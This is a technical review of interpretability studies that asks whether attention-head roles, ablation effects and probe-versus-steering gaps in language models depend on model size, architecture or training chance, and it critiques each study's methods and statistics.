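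The gains don't show what the removed heads were doing, because zero ablation also removes a head's average output. An improvement could come from shifting the input to later layers rather than from removing a harmful signal. Nam and colleagues had found that few heads interfere consistently whatever the state of the other heads, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' search for a combination of heads whose removal helps when everything else is intact.

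Their theory shows how ordinary training could produce a head whose removal helps. It uses a toy attention model with three heads and two equally common tasks. Both tasks have an input U, which is randomly 1 or −1. The right answer in task A doesn't depend on U, while in task B it includes the term a·U, where a is fixed. The toy model processes each input number separately, so its treatment of U can't depend on the task, and it must multiply U by the same coefficient w in both. The squared error due to U is w² in task A and (a − w)² in task B, so their average is smallest when w = a/2.

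When a = 2, the trained model uses w = 1 and has an error of 1 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random starting values concentrates this conflicting feature in a particular head. Removing that head sets w to 0, so the error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. The head hurts task A even though training found the best compromise between the two tasks.

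The proof shows that beneficial ablations are not necessarily a sign of failed or unfinished training. Nguyen and colleagues present it as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the gains in SmolLM3 or the other models. The toy model is given ready-made features, has one layer and doesn't allow for self-repair. It also predicts worse performance on some other task, whereas the accuracy gains were measured on the task used to choose the heads.

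The theory doesn't include model size, but size might matter. The compromise arises only because the toy model can't distinguish the two tasks. A larger model that could distinguish them might use U in one and ignore it in the other, and then removing a head would not help. The experiments can't test this because all three models are about the same size.

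## Is model size the cause, or the architecture and the training run?

Language models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. They may have different training text, tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) or attention-layer designs, and each starts training from its own random initial weights. Any of these differences could affect which heads matter.

### The 2024 case for one algorithm at every size

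Early evidence suggested that size changes which heads perform a task but not how they perform it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connected heads and MLPs that keeps at least 80% of a model's performance on a task when the rest of the network receives values from an altered prompt. They used four tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks.

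Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and average number of circuit components of 0.60 to 0.90 across the tasks. Individual heads also changed roles during training. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed steady.

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether a model's method changes when the heads carrying it out change. They split the indirect-object task into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass that information on, and a last group raises the score of the right name or lowers that of the wrong one. For each step, they divided the effect of patching the expected heads by the effect of patching every head that could have done that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last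 step, in every model from 160M to 2.8B parameters, and they stayed steady once the circuit had formed.

This is good evidence for a shared algorithm on a simple task, but it doesn't show that removing the same kind of head does the same damage at every size. Gupta and colleagues found name-copying heads in all six of their Pythia models, yet removing them hurt performance only in the larger three. Tigges and colleagues also noted that they had studied only one model family. Later researchers have compared different families at similar sizes, and several training runs of a single architecture.

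### Heads that share keys and values

Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own query, key and value matrices. Many newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h heads and n sets, each set serves r = h/n heads. Counting from zero, head i computes

output = softmax(Q_i · K_gᵀ / √d) · V_g, where g = i/r rounded down

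In a layer with 12 heads and two sets of keys and values, heads 0 to 5 use the first set and heads 6 to 11 use the second. Each head has its own queries, so heads that share a set can still attend to different tokens, but they copy from the same values. Developers use this design to save memory, because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of every earlier token.

Sharing also changes what an ablation removes. Zeroing one set of values silences every head in its group.

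### Pythia against Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention type affects circuits more than parameter count does. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on the indirect-object task, removing heads until 80% of the answer margin was gone, starting with those whose removal did the most damage. Layers in the table are numbered from zero.

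| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads sharing each key-value set | Intact margin (logits) | Ablations for 80% damage | Layer of top head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.29 | 5 | 8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 1 | 0.41 | 2 | 12 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0.55 | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 14 | 7 | 0.39 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 12 | 6 | 1.37 | 1 | 0 |
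| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 28 | 7 | 0.79 | 1 | 0 |

Every Qwen2.5 model needed one ablation, while the Pythia models needed two to five. Removing the top head alone made the margin negative in the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, at −0.15 for 0.5B and −1.03 for 1.5B. At 7B it cut the margin by 89.6%, leaving it just above zero.

But one ablation in Qwen2.5 removes a shared set, and therefore six or seven heads at once. That is half a layer in the two smaller models and a quarter of a layer in the largest. Qwen2.5 therefore lost six or seven heads while Pythia lost two to five, which reverses the comparison. Counting each shared set as one unit doesn't restore the original comparison either, because one ablation removes 0.9% of the units in Qwen2.5 7B and about 2% in the smaller two, whereas Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B lost 80% of their margins after losing 0.5% and 0.3% of their heads.

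The Pythia margins in Venkatesh's experiment are also surprisingly small, about a tenth of those Gupta and colleagues measured in a set of Pythia models that included the 1.4B and 6.9B. In Venkatesh's experiment, the right name was at most 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one, so losing 0.44 logits was enough to count as 80% damage in any of the Pythia models.

Relative to the number of layers, Pythia's top head moves earlier as the models grow, from two-thirds of the way through the network to the halfway point. Its layer number rises from 8 to 12 to 16, but the total number of layers grows faster.

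The controls for Qwen2.5 were weak. Its top heads at 1.5B and 7B are in the first layer, but Venkatesh compared them with a random head from the middle of the network, whose removal did no damage. Xu found that removing random heads from the first layer of OLMo 1B can do severe damage. A fair control would remove another group of heads from the first layer.

### The abrupt change in factual recall

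Venkatesh also tested recall of 493 simple facts, such as the capital of France. Removing attention in the first layer lowered accuracy by 36.4% in Qwen2.5 0.5B, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. In the 0.5B model, the most important head was in layer 4 instead. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, in which recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck above some size between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

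Three models are too few to establish a sudden transition. With one model below the proposed threshold and two above it, the results could equally reflect a gradual change or a peculiarity of the smallest model. The paper is also inconsistent about that model, stating in one place that 80% damage takes eight ablations and in another that it takes one.

The bottleneck may not be specific to facts, either. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, head 6 in the first layer was the most important head for both factual recall and the indirect-object task. In the 7B model, the top heads for the two tasks belong to the same group. If removing the same heads breaks two unrelated tasks, those heads probably do basic processing that most tasks need, like the universal heads in other Llama and Qwen models. If so, the larger Qwen2.5 models rely more on their first layer for everything, including facts.

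In Pythia, the effect of size depended on which facts Venkatesh used. On the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew, reaching 80% damage took 135, 50 and 93 ablations, from the smallest model to the largest. On all the facts that each model knew, it took 135, 36 and 4. The largest model was therefore almost as concentrated as Qwen2.5 on all the facts it knew, but very diffuse on the 84 shared facts.

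The best evidence for Venkatesh's argument comes from induction. Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B needed 22 and 28 ablations on repeated random tokens, while the Qwen2.5 models needed two, six and six. The first layer probably isn't responsible for this difference, because Qwen2.5's strongest induction heads are in the middle and later layers. But ablating six shared sets could remove as many as 36 heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B model.

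Even without these problems, comparing two model families could not show that the type of attention is the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual recall prompts differed too, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. A proper test would require training two models that differ only in whether their attention heads share keys and values.

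*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) gives Venkatesh some indirect support. It examined a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses all of a layer's keys and values into one shared representation. All five induction heads it found, out of 192 heads, were in layer 12. The paper suggests that sharing causes induction heads to concentrate in one layer, but this is a hypothesis about a single model.

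### Three models of one size

Xu held model size roughly constant and applied the same method to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The method selects heads by where they attend, replaces their outputs with averages and compares the damage with that from doing the same to random heads in the same layers. The table gives the harm on the indirect-object task in percentage points of accuracy, so a negative number means removal helped.

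| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 82 | −6 | −26 |
| Induction heads | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Five heads attending to the right name | −7 | 17 | 18 |
| Five heads attending to the repeated name | 33 | 32 | −1 |

Removing previous-token heads almost destroyed Pythia 1B's ability to do the task but slightly improved OLMo 1B's performance. The two effects differ by 88 points, although the models are the same size. The gain in OLMoE is harder to interpret. Other words often outrank both names in that model, so removing the heads may have helped mainly by making those words less likely.

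Heads that attend to the right name show a smaller reversal. In OLMoE, removing them did 34 times as much damage as removing random heads. In Pythia 1B, removing them helped by 7 points, about one standard deviation more than removing random heads did (a gain of 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0). The answer is probably already in Pythia's residual stream before those heads act.

Xu repeated the comparison on three other tasks. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared the same most important kind of head and a similar effect size. The clearest reversal was on a task whose prompts say where two people live and then ask about one of them. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the right city raised Pythia 1B's accuracy from 49% to 86%, but lowered OLMo 1B's by 27 points and OLMoE's by 9.

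In Pythia 1B, four of those five heads were mainly attention sinks. Xu excluded such heads and selected five others, and removing these lowered accuracy by 16 points. Excluding sinks failed in OLMo 1B, where some sinks helped with the task. Sinks make up 78% of heads in OLMo 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 54% in Pythia 1B. The share is 43% in Pythia 160M and 58% in Pythia 410M. The gap between OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B is larger than any gap among these three Pythia sizes.

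Xu found that in OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads did more damage than removing task-specific heads on three of the four tasks. Xu suggests that models which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks may build other skills on top of previous-token attention, but the evidence so far comes from three tasks in one model.

### Numbers and retrieval in other families

Models in one family can solve a task in similar ways across several sizes. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, plus Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". All six models answered correctly at least 98% of the time.

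The researchers ran each model on a question whose answer was "No", then replaced one head's output with the output it gave when the numbers were swapped and the answer was "Yes". A score of 1 means the replacement fully restored the "Yes" answer. In every Qwen model, one or two heads in a single layer stood out. True and false comparisons were hard to tell apart in the residual stream before that layer and easy to tell apart after it, so these heads appear to create the signal that distinguishes them.

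In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was already present several layers before the highest-scoring head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the work is spread over many components in these models. The head scores support this for Gemma, where the top two heads scored 0.08 and 0.07, but not for Llama, where they scored 0.23 and 0.09, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5 7B (0.22 and 0.13).

All six models use grouped-query attention, so that design doesn't guarantee a concentrated circuit. The comparison can't completely separate model family from size, because the two models outside the Qwen family are also the two largest. But the signal appears in different ways in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are close in size.

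Retrieval heads vary between families as well. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random five-character code in long passages from books and asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to recall it. (RoPE is a common method of encoding the positions of tokens.) The share of heads that Bayram classed as retrieval heads didn't follow the type of attention:

| Model | Type of attention | Share of retrieval heads | Difference in query weights |
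|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Standard | 4.1% | +0.47 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Standard | 8.5% | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grouped-query | 4.6% | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grouped-query | 7.5% | −0.49 |

The last column gives the difference in query-weight size between retrieval heads and other heads, in standard deviations. Retrieval heads have larger query weights in OLMo 2 and smaller ones in Qwen2.5, and both differences are statistically reliable. The two Llama differences are not statistically reliable after Bayram accounts for the similarity of heads within a layer. The two positive values near 0.5 both come from models with standard attention, so attention type might matter, but Bayram notes that four models are too few to identify the cause.

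Removing the retrieval heads stopped both OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 from recalling the code, while removing the same number of random heads had no effect. The heads therefore have the same function in both models, even though their weights differ in opposite directions. Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the test: two detection methods agreed on only 22% of them in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo 2.

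Some effects that seem to come from the model may come from the task. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involved finding facts in companies' annual reports. They removed the retrieval heads for each task in turn and measured the damage to performance on all eight. The damage from removing a given task's heads in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. Which tasks suffered was more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared. A study that tests small and large models on different tasks could therefore easily mistake a fragile task for a fragile model.

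### Size also changes the shape of the network

Even within one model family, adding parameters changes several things at once. From Pythia 1.4B to 2.8B, the network gets deeper, the number of heads per layer doubles and each head becomes narrower. The harm from removing retrieval heads also becomes clearly positive between these two sizes. All three Pythia models in that experiment with 16 or fewer heads per layer recovered from the removal, and none of the three with 32 or more did. The number of heads per layer therefore fits the result as well as the number of parameters does.

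Changing one part of the design at a time would help separate the effects of size, architecture and training. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) varied the number of heads while keeping the total width at 512 dimensions. It measured how distinct the heads' attention patterns were on a scale from 0 (alike) to 1 (no overlap). With more heads, this score rose from 0.42 to 0.85, while prediction loss improved only from 2.86 to 2.80. Ordinary transformers may behave differently, because this model has an unusual design that keeps the heads' computations in separate channels. Still, the result shows that changing the number of heads can change how specialised they are with almost no effect on how well the model predicts text.

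### Copies of the same model

The remaining alternative to size is chance, which Bali and colleagues measured with their repeatedly trained copies. They averaged each head's best match over all the other copies:

stability of head i = average over copies n of [ max over heads j of s(i, j) ]

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts. The study covered 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters, but included only five copies of each 12-layer design.

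The gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Larger models tend to have more layers, so chance may affect them more, although nobody has run this test on networks as deep as the larger Pythia models. The 12-layer models were also trained on more text, from a different source, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of depth.

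Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, though the correlations were small and noisy.

The training method also affected stability. When Bali and colleagues switched from the Adam optimizer to AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, heads in the deeper models became clearly more stable, and the models' ability to predict text barely changed. Two developers could therefore train models of the same size that predict text about equally well but differ in how repeatable their heads are.

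The residual stream was more similar between copies than the heads were. The copies may divide the work differently among their heads and still reach much the same running total, which would explain why they perform alike. But the researchers measured the residual stream with a different similarity score, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Why one run per size is not enough

When researchers measure an ablation in one small model and one large one, the difference they observe has two parts:

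observed difference = effect of size + (chance in the large run − chance in the small run)

Studies that train each model only once can't estimate how much the results would vary between training runs. Testing on thousands of prompts doesn't help, because the resulting interval only shows how much the results would vary with different prompts.

Suppose the harm from removing retrieval heads varied between training runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits (an invented figure). The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.42 logits even if size had no effect, so the jump of 0.50 logits that Gupta and colleagues found between Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B could easily be due to chance.

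A consistent trend over many sizes is harder to explain by chance. In that experiment, the three largest harms occurred in the three largest models. If neither size nor anything that changes with it made a difference, this would happen one time in 20. That is reasonable evidence that the pattern is not an accident of training, but it doesn't show whether the number of parameters, layers or heads per layer is responsible.

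Trott's study of previous-token heads includes nine training runs at each model size, so it can separate the effect of size from chance. The growth of previous-token attention during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. The growth was earlier and stronger in larger models, and chance is unlikely to explain this difference (p < 0.001). This is the right kind of evidence for an effect of size, but it doesn't extend to ablations.

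Xu recommends drawing at least five random sets of control heads whenever an ablation has a large effect or an unexpected sign. The same reasoning supports using several training runs, but these cost far more. The extra Pythia runs that Trott used stop at 410 million parameters, well below the sizes where the retrieval-head result changes sign. Researchers could still remove retrieval heads from the nine copies of the 410M model. This would show how much the harm varies by chance at one of the sizes where Gupta and colleagues found the harm to be slightly negative.

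## Why do the layers where a mechanism can be read differ from the layers that carry it out?

The components where a signal is easiest to read are often not the ones that carry out the mechanism. A researcher may find information in one layer but be able to change the model's answer only by intervening in another layer, or on a different part of the same head. Most studies of head roles assume that the two locations match, because they look for a signal, such as an attention pattern or a gate that opens at newlines, and then remove or alter the components where it is strongest.

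This complicates comparisons across model sizes. A larger model could keep the readable signal but lose its effect on the answer, or the reverse. A researcher who checked only one of the two would draw the wrong conclusion about whether the role was still present.

### Reading a signal and changing an answer

Researchers usually read information from a layer with a linear probe. They run a model on many labelled prompts (joyful and sad sentences, say), record the residual stream vector h at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. An accurate probe shows that h contains the information in a simple form, but not that any later layer uses it. To test whether a later layer does, researchers can steer the model by adding a chosen direction to h while the model runs.

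Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared reading with steering in three models that process text, sound and images. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which has 28 layers (0 to 27), emotion probes trained on sound or images and tested on text worked best at layer 27. To steer the model, they added a "joy" direction, computed from the average difference between joyful and neutral inputs, while it responded to 30 neutral prompts. Each added vector was 12% as long as the vector it changed. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each response expressed joy.

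| Layers steered | Change with the joy direction | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| 18 only | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| 27 only | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The researchers report a gap of about 26 times, but that figure compares four steering additions with one. Steering layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of steering layer 27, though the interval for layer 18 (−0.004 to +0.313) just includes zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later head or MLP can respond to a change there.

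The best layer for reading with a probe sometimes comes before the best layer for steering, as it did in one of the three models, MiniCPM-o 4.5. In all three, steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through the layers, while the best probe layer ranged from 29% to 100%.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) separates reading from use within a single model, Llama 3.2 1B. It breaks the model's activity into features, learned directions that ideally each stand for one concept, and traces which features feed a probe and which feed the next-token prediction. Removing features that feed only the probe changed none of the model's top predictions. Removing features that feed only the prediction changed all of them and left the probe's score almost the same. The split is partly built into the design, because the probe-only group excludes every feature in the traced output circuit.

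*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also reports that removing features shared by the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. A probe can therefore pick up both information that the model uses and information that the model ignores.

Neither result requires a large model. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap, but only some predict that it changes with model size.

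### One gate for many channels

Jiang and Zhang offer an explanation specific to Mamba-2, where all the channels in a head share one gate. Each head has to respond to newlines, start-of-text tokens and everything else through that gate, so no kind of token has its own unit. The gate still shows which tokens the head reacts to, but overlapping sets of heads carry out the mechanism, and any one probe finds only some of those heads.

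Their best evidence comes from altering the same heads in two ways. They selected the start-token specialists by gate signal and first changed only the gate, either zeroing its input or setting it to its median. They then silenced the heads' output instead. They did the same to specialist channels in the original Mamba, where every channel has its own gate. The table shows the rise in prediction loss on WikiText-2, in nats.

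| Model and prediction | Gate input zeroed | Gate at its median | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mamba 130M, after start token | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Original Mamba 130M, newline | 0.93 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Original Mamba 2.8B, after start token | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Original Mamba 2.8B, newline | 0.03 | 3.03 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, after start token | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, newline | −0.08 | −0.03 | 3.74 |
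| Mamba-2 2.7B, after start token | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, newline | 0.16 | 0.16 | 7.32 |

In Mamba-2, changing the gate raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 15%. Silencing the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, and an increase of 7.3 nats cuts that probability to about 1/1,500 of its original value. The heads matter, but the signal that identified them carries very little of their effect.

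In the original Mamba, zeroing the gate did 76% to 91% as much damage as silencing the output on predictions after the start token. The contrast with Mamba-2 supports the shared-gate explanation, but zeroing the gate has different effects in the two models. In the original Mamba, it sets the whole timestep to zero, so the channel adds nothing to its memory, which is close to silencing it. In Mamba-2, it removes only the part of the timestep that depends on the current token, and a learned constant keeps the head writing at a default rate.

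After the start token, the median edit did 8% and 21% as much damage as silencing in the two original Mamba models, and 6% and 2% as much in the two Mamba-2 models. If the edit means the same thing in both designs, much of the contrast between the designs disappears, at least between the two smaller models.

A simpler version of the shared-gate idea is that Mamba-2 heads look less specialised only because each one averages over many channels. Jiang and Zhang tested this with random bucketing. They randomly divided the 5,120 channels in each layer of the original Mamba 2.8B into groups, averaged the gate signals within each group and classified the groups as if they were heads. Groups of 64 channels give 80 groups per layer, which matches the number of heads per layer in Mamba-2 2.7B.

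When the original Mamba's channels were averaged in groups, the share of start-token specialists stayed at 29% to 30% for every group size from 1 to 64, and the share of dual units stayed at 28% to 30%. In Mamba-2 2.7B, the shares are 5% and 35%. Averaging alone therefore doesn't make the original Mamba's channels resemble Mamba-2's heads.

The test can't isolate the effect of the shared gate, because channels that trained with their own gates and were then grouped at random differ from channels that trained together under one gate. The two models also differ in head width, memory size and training data. In groups of 64, every random group is close to its layer's average, so whole layers pass or fail the threshold together. The researchers therefore ran their ablations on groups of 8, where the differentials were no larger than 0.7 nats.

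A cleaner experiment would be to train several Mamba-2 models that differ only in how many channels share a gate, such as 1, 8 and 64. If sharing is the cause, the gap between changing the gate and silencing the output should widen as more channels share a gate. Even a positive result would explain the gap in only one family of models, because Qwen2.5-Omni has a similar gap and no such gates.

### Work spread over more layers and units

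Larger models may spread a function over more components. Each component could then hold a readable copy of the signal, while altering any single one would change little. Judging by Wang's ablations, the induction function in GPT-2 medium is spread over several heads in this way.

In the original Mamba, the layer that matters most for start-of-text predictions, the first, seems to lose importance as the model grows. Jiang and Zhang silenced the specialist channels in the first layer alone and then in all layers. Silencing them in the first layer alone produced 46% of the total effect at 130M parameters (1.81 of 3.97 nats), but only 13% at 2.8B (0.25 of 1.87 nats).

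But the first layer is also a smaller part of the larger network, which has 64 layers instead of 24. If the effect were spread evenly across layers, the first layer would account for about 4% of it at 130M and 1.6% at 2.8B. Its actual share is 11 times that in the small model and more than 8 times that in the large one. Silencing the first layer's specialists also removes fewer channels in the larger model, since they make up 76% of the layer at 130M (about 1,170 channels) and 10% at 2.8B (about 510). Those 510 channels are only about 0.5% of the larger model's specialists, yet silencing them produces 13% of the effect.

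Jiang and Zhang warn against concluding that start-of-text processing broadens as models grow. Silencing specialists in the middle third of the layers had almost no effect on these predictions at either model size (differentials of 0.05 nats), so the effect has not moved into those layers.

Better evidence for spreading comes from AI agents that store facts from earlier conversations and look them up later. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues studied three operations in one such system, mem0. Write extracts facts from a conversation; Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact; and Read answers a question from the stored facts.

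They traced the MLP features behind each operation in four sizes of Qwen3. To test whether the features mattered, they zeroed the ten most recurrent ones and measured the change in the probability of the intact model's preferred token. The causal gap is the absolute difference between this change and the change from zeroing ten random features in the same layers.

| Qwen3 model | Write | Manage | Read |
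|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

Removing the features for Write and Read had no detectable effect at 0.6B and a large one at 4B, but the gaps shrank in larger models. If those models used more than ten features for each operation, removing more should have restored the effect. To test this, Mao and colleagues increased the number of zeroed Write features from 10 to 100. The gap hardly changed at 4B (0.70 to 0.72), but it rose from 0.22 to 0.36 at 8B and from 0.35 to 0.41 at 14B.

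So the larger models use more features, but this may not explain the whole decline. With 100 features removed, the gap at 8B was still only half the gap at 4B, and the 14B model had a larger gap than the 8B model throughout.

The apparent start at 4B is also uncertain. The 0.6B model answered 34% of the test questions correctly, so something in it extracts and uses facts. The tracing method holds attention patterns fixed and follows only the MLPs, so it would miss work done by attention heads. With another memory system, A-MEM, which asks the model for keywords and tags instead of free-form sentences, Write features already had a sizeable effect at 0.6B. However, the order held in Gemma 3, where Manage features had a clear effect at 1B and the other two operations caught up at 4B.

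Some of these features had very different effects in the full memory system than in the single-step test. When Mao and colleagues silenced the Write and Read features in the full system, the share of facts recalled fell from 90% to 24% at 8B. At 14B it rose from 92% to 97%, although ten Write features had clearly mattered in the single-step test. At 4B, where those ten features had mattered most, recall fell only from 84% to 79%, possibly because the model can word a fact differently and still record it.

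Strengthening the features helped consistently only at 8B, by two or three points. At 4B, multiplying them by 5 cut recall to 22%, while multiplying them by 10 left it at 87%. The 14B result is consistent with many components making overlapping contributions to the task, but the 4B results are too erratic for any simple explanation.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for the same spreading across whole layers. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of a deep Qwen model from each layer of a separately trained shallow one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to do the same computation in smaller steps instead of adding new kinds of computation at the end.

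If the gap exists because the mechanism is spread across many components, altering all of them together should close it. Researchers could add components to an intervention one at a time and record how many it takes to reach half of the full effect in each model. That number should rise with model size, while the full effect stays about the same.

### A signal that outgrows its influence

A model might also write information into its residual stream more and more strongly while the later layers hardly use it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) gives this explanation in a study of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested eight snapshots of each model, from training step 1,000 to 143,000, on four kinds of task.

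For every combination, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the right answer from the residual stream and how well the model's own output scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Both measures are the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xun also measured how much the model's answer changed after adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at the layer the probe had read from.

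The probe scored at least 0.99 at every size from the first snapshot onwards. The models' own outputs took much longer to score well, with Pythia 12B starting at 0.524 and reaching 0.909 only in the last snapshot. Steering had an effect outside the range for random directions in 5 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, where about two would be expected by chance. Four of the five effects were negative, meaning that the push toward the right answer lowered its score, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect, at step 8,000 in the 12B model, had disappeared by step 16,000.

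To explain the weak steering, Xun compared two quantities. The headroom C is the typical size of the residual stream's component along the probe direction. The write-in is the effect of adding one unit of that direction, divided by the headroom:

write-in = (change in answer score from one added unit) / C

The answer score here is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among all other tokens. The table gives how much C grew between the first and last snapshots, and the noise floor, which is the typical size of the effect from a random direction.

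| Pythia model | Growth in headroom during training | Noise floor (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2.0 times | 0.0040 |
| 410M | 8.1 times | 0.0060 |
| 1B | 3.0 times | 0.0062 |
| 2.8B | 46.9 times | 0.0118 |
| 6.9B | 37.7 times | 0.0286 |
| 12B | 56.8 times | 0.0328 |

At the end of training, the write-in was 0.07% in the 2.8B model and 0.11% in the two larger ones. Xun concludes that the model writes a signal increasingly strongly, but its later layers use that signal less and less.

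The finding that headroom grows during training within each model is solid, but headroom doesn't rise steadily from one model size to the next. The write-in is much less informative because it divides a change in logits by a length in the residual stream. It therefore isn't really a share, and it shrinks whenever C grows and the effect stays the same.

The effects are also too small to measure. In the finished 12B model, C is 2.16, so a write-in of 0.11% changes the logits by about 0.002. The noise floor is 14 times as large, equivalent to a write-in of 1.5%, and the experiment couldn't reliably have distinguished an effect of that size from zero.

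Another difficulty is that the relative size of the push changed during training. In the 12B model, one added unit was 26 times as large as the natural component along that direction at step 1,000, but less than half as large as that component by the end of training. Xun reports that stronger pushes didn't help either, so it is less likely that the test failed because the pushes were too weak. By comparison, the successful steering in Qwen2.5-Omni scaled each push to the whole residual stream and applied it at four layers.

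The probe's near-perfect accuracy at step 1,000 is also surprising, because the 12B model's answers were hardly better than guesses at that point. The tasks compare prompts with controlled formats, so the probe may have detected a feature of the wording that the model did not need for its answers. Such a signal could grow during training without affecting the answers.

Researchers could test this explanation against the possibility that the work has only spread across layers. They would replace the signal at every layer at once with its natural value from a prompt with the opposite answer. This swap would change the answer less and less as models grow if later layers don't use the signal, but it should still change the answer at every size if the work has only spread out.

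### Stages that exist at every size

This difference might have little to do with model size. If every language model first gathers information, then combines it and finally turns it into words, researchers would find different parts of a mechanism in different layers in models of any size.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposed four stages. Early layers combine word fragments into meaningful units. The next layers build up features of the text, later layers turn those features into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the prediction by removing what is no longer needed. Probes become much more accurate in the second stage, although the model makes little progress toward predicting the next token. If this account is right, information should be readable in earlier layers than the ones that turn it into an answer.

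Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half barely did, although it affected the current prediction just as much. The layers in the second half seem to refine the output without building on one another.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to locate the stages using versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B from before and after training to follow instructions. The tasks included writing in capital letters and avoiding commas. For each task, they found a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction and chose an anchor layer where adding this direction worked best.

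They then copied the weights of a single head or neuron from the trained model into the untrained one and measured how far the residual stream at the anchor layer moved toward the instruction direction:

restored share = (similarity after copying − similarity before) / (similarity in trained model − similarity before)

Copying weights shows where training stored the new behaviour. The researchers also copied activations, the outputs a component produces on a given prompt, to see where the information passes through. Copying weights identified mostly neurons in early layers, and copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers.

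On the capital-letters task, removing a few of these middle heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. The early neurons passed both tests, and so did a set of neurons after the anchor layer. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are the source of the instruction, middle heads aggregate it, and late neurons execute it.

This would explain why a task can depend on heads that are poor places to install it. A probe might detect the instruction most clearly after heads in the middle layers have gathered it, even though the weights that create it are in earlier layers and the neurons that act on it are in later ones.

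The link between the source and the heads looks much the same at all three model sizes. The researchers traced back from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them, then compared these with the neurons they had found by copying weights. The average overlap was 35% at 3B, 34% at 8B and 37% at 13B, which is evidence against the idea that the stages separate only in larger models.

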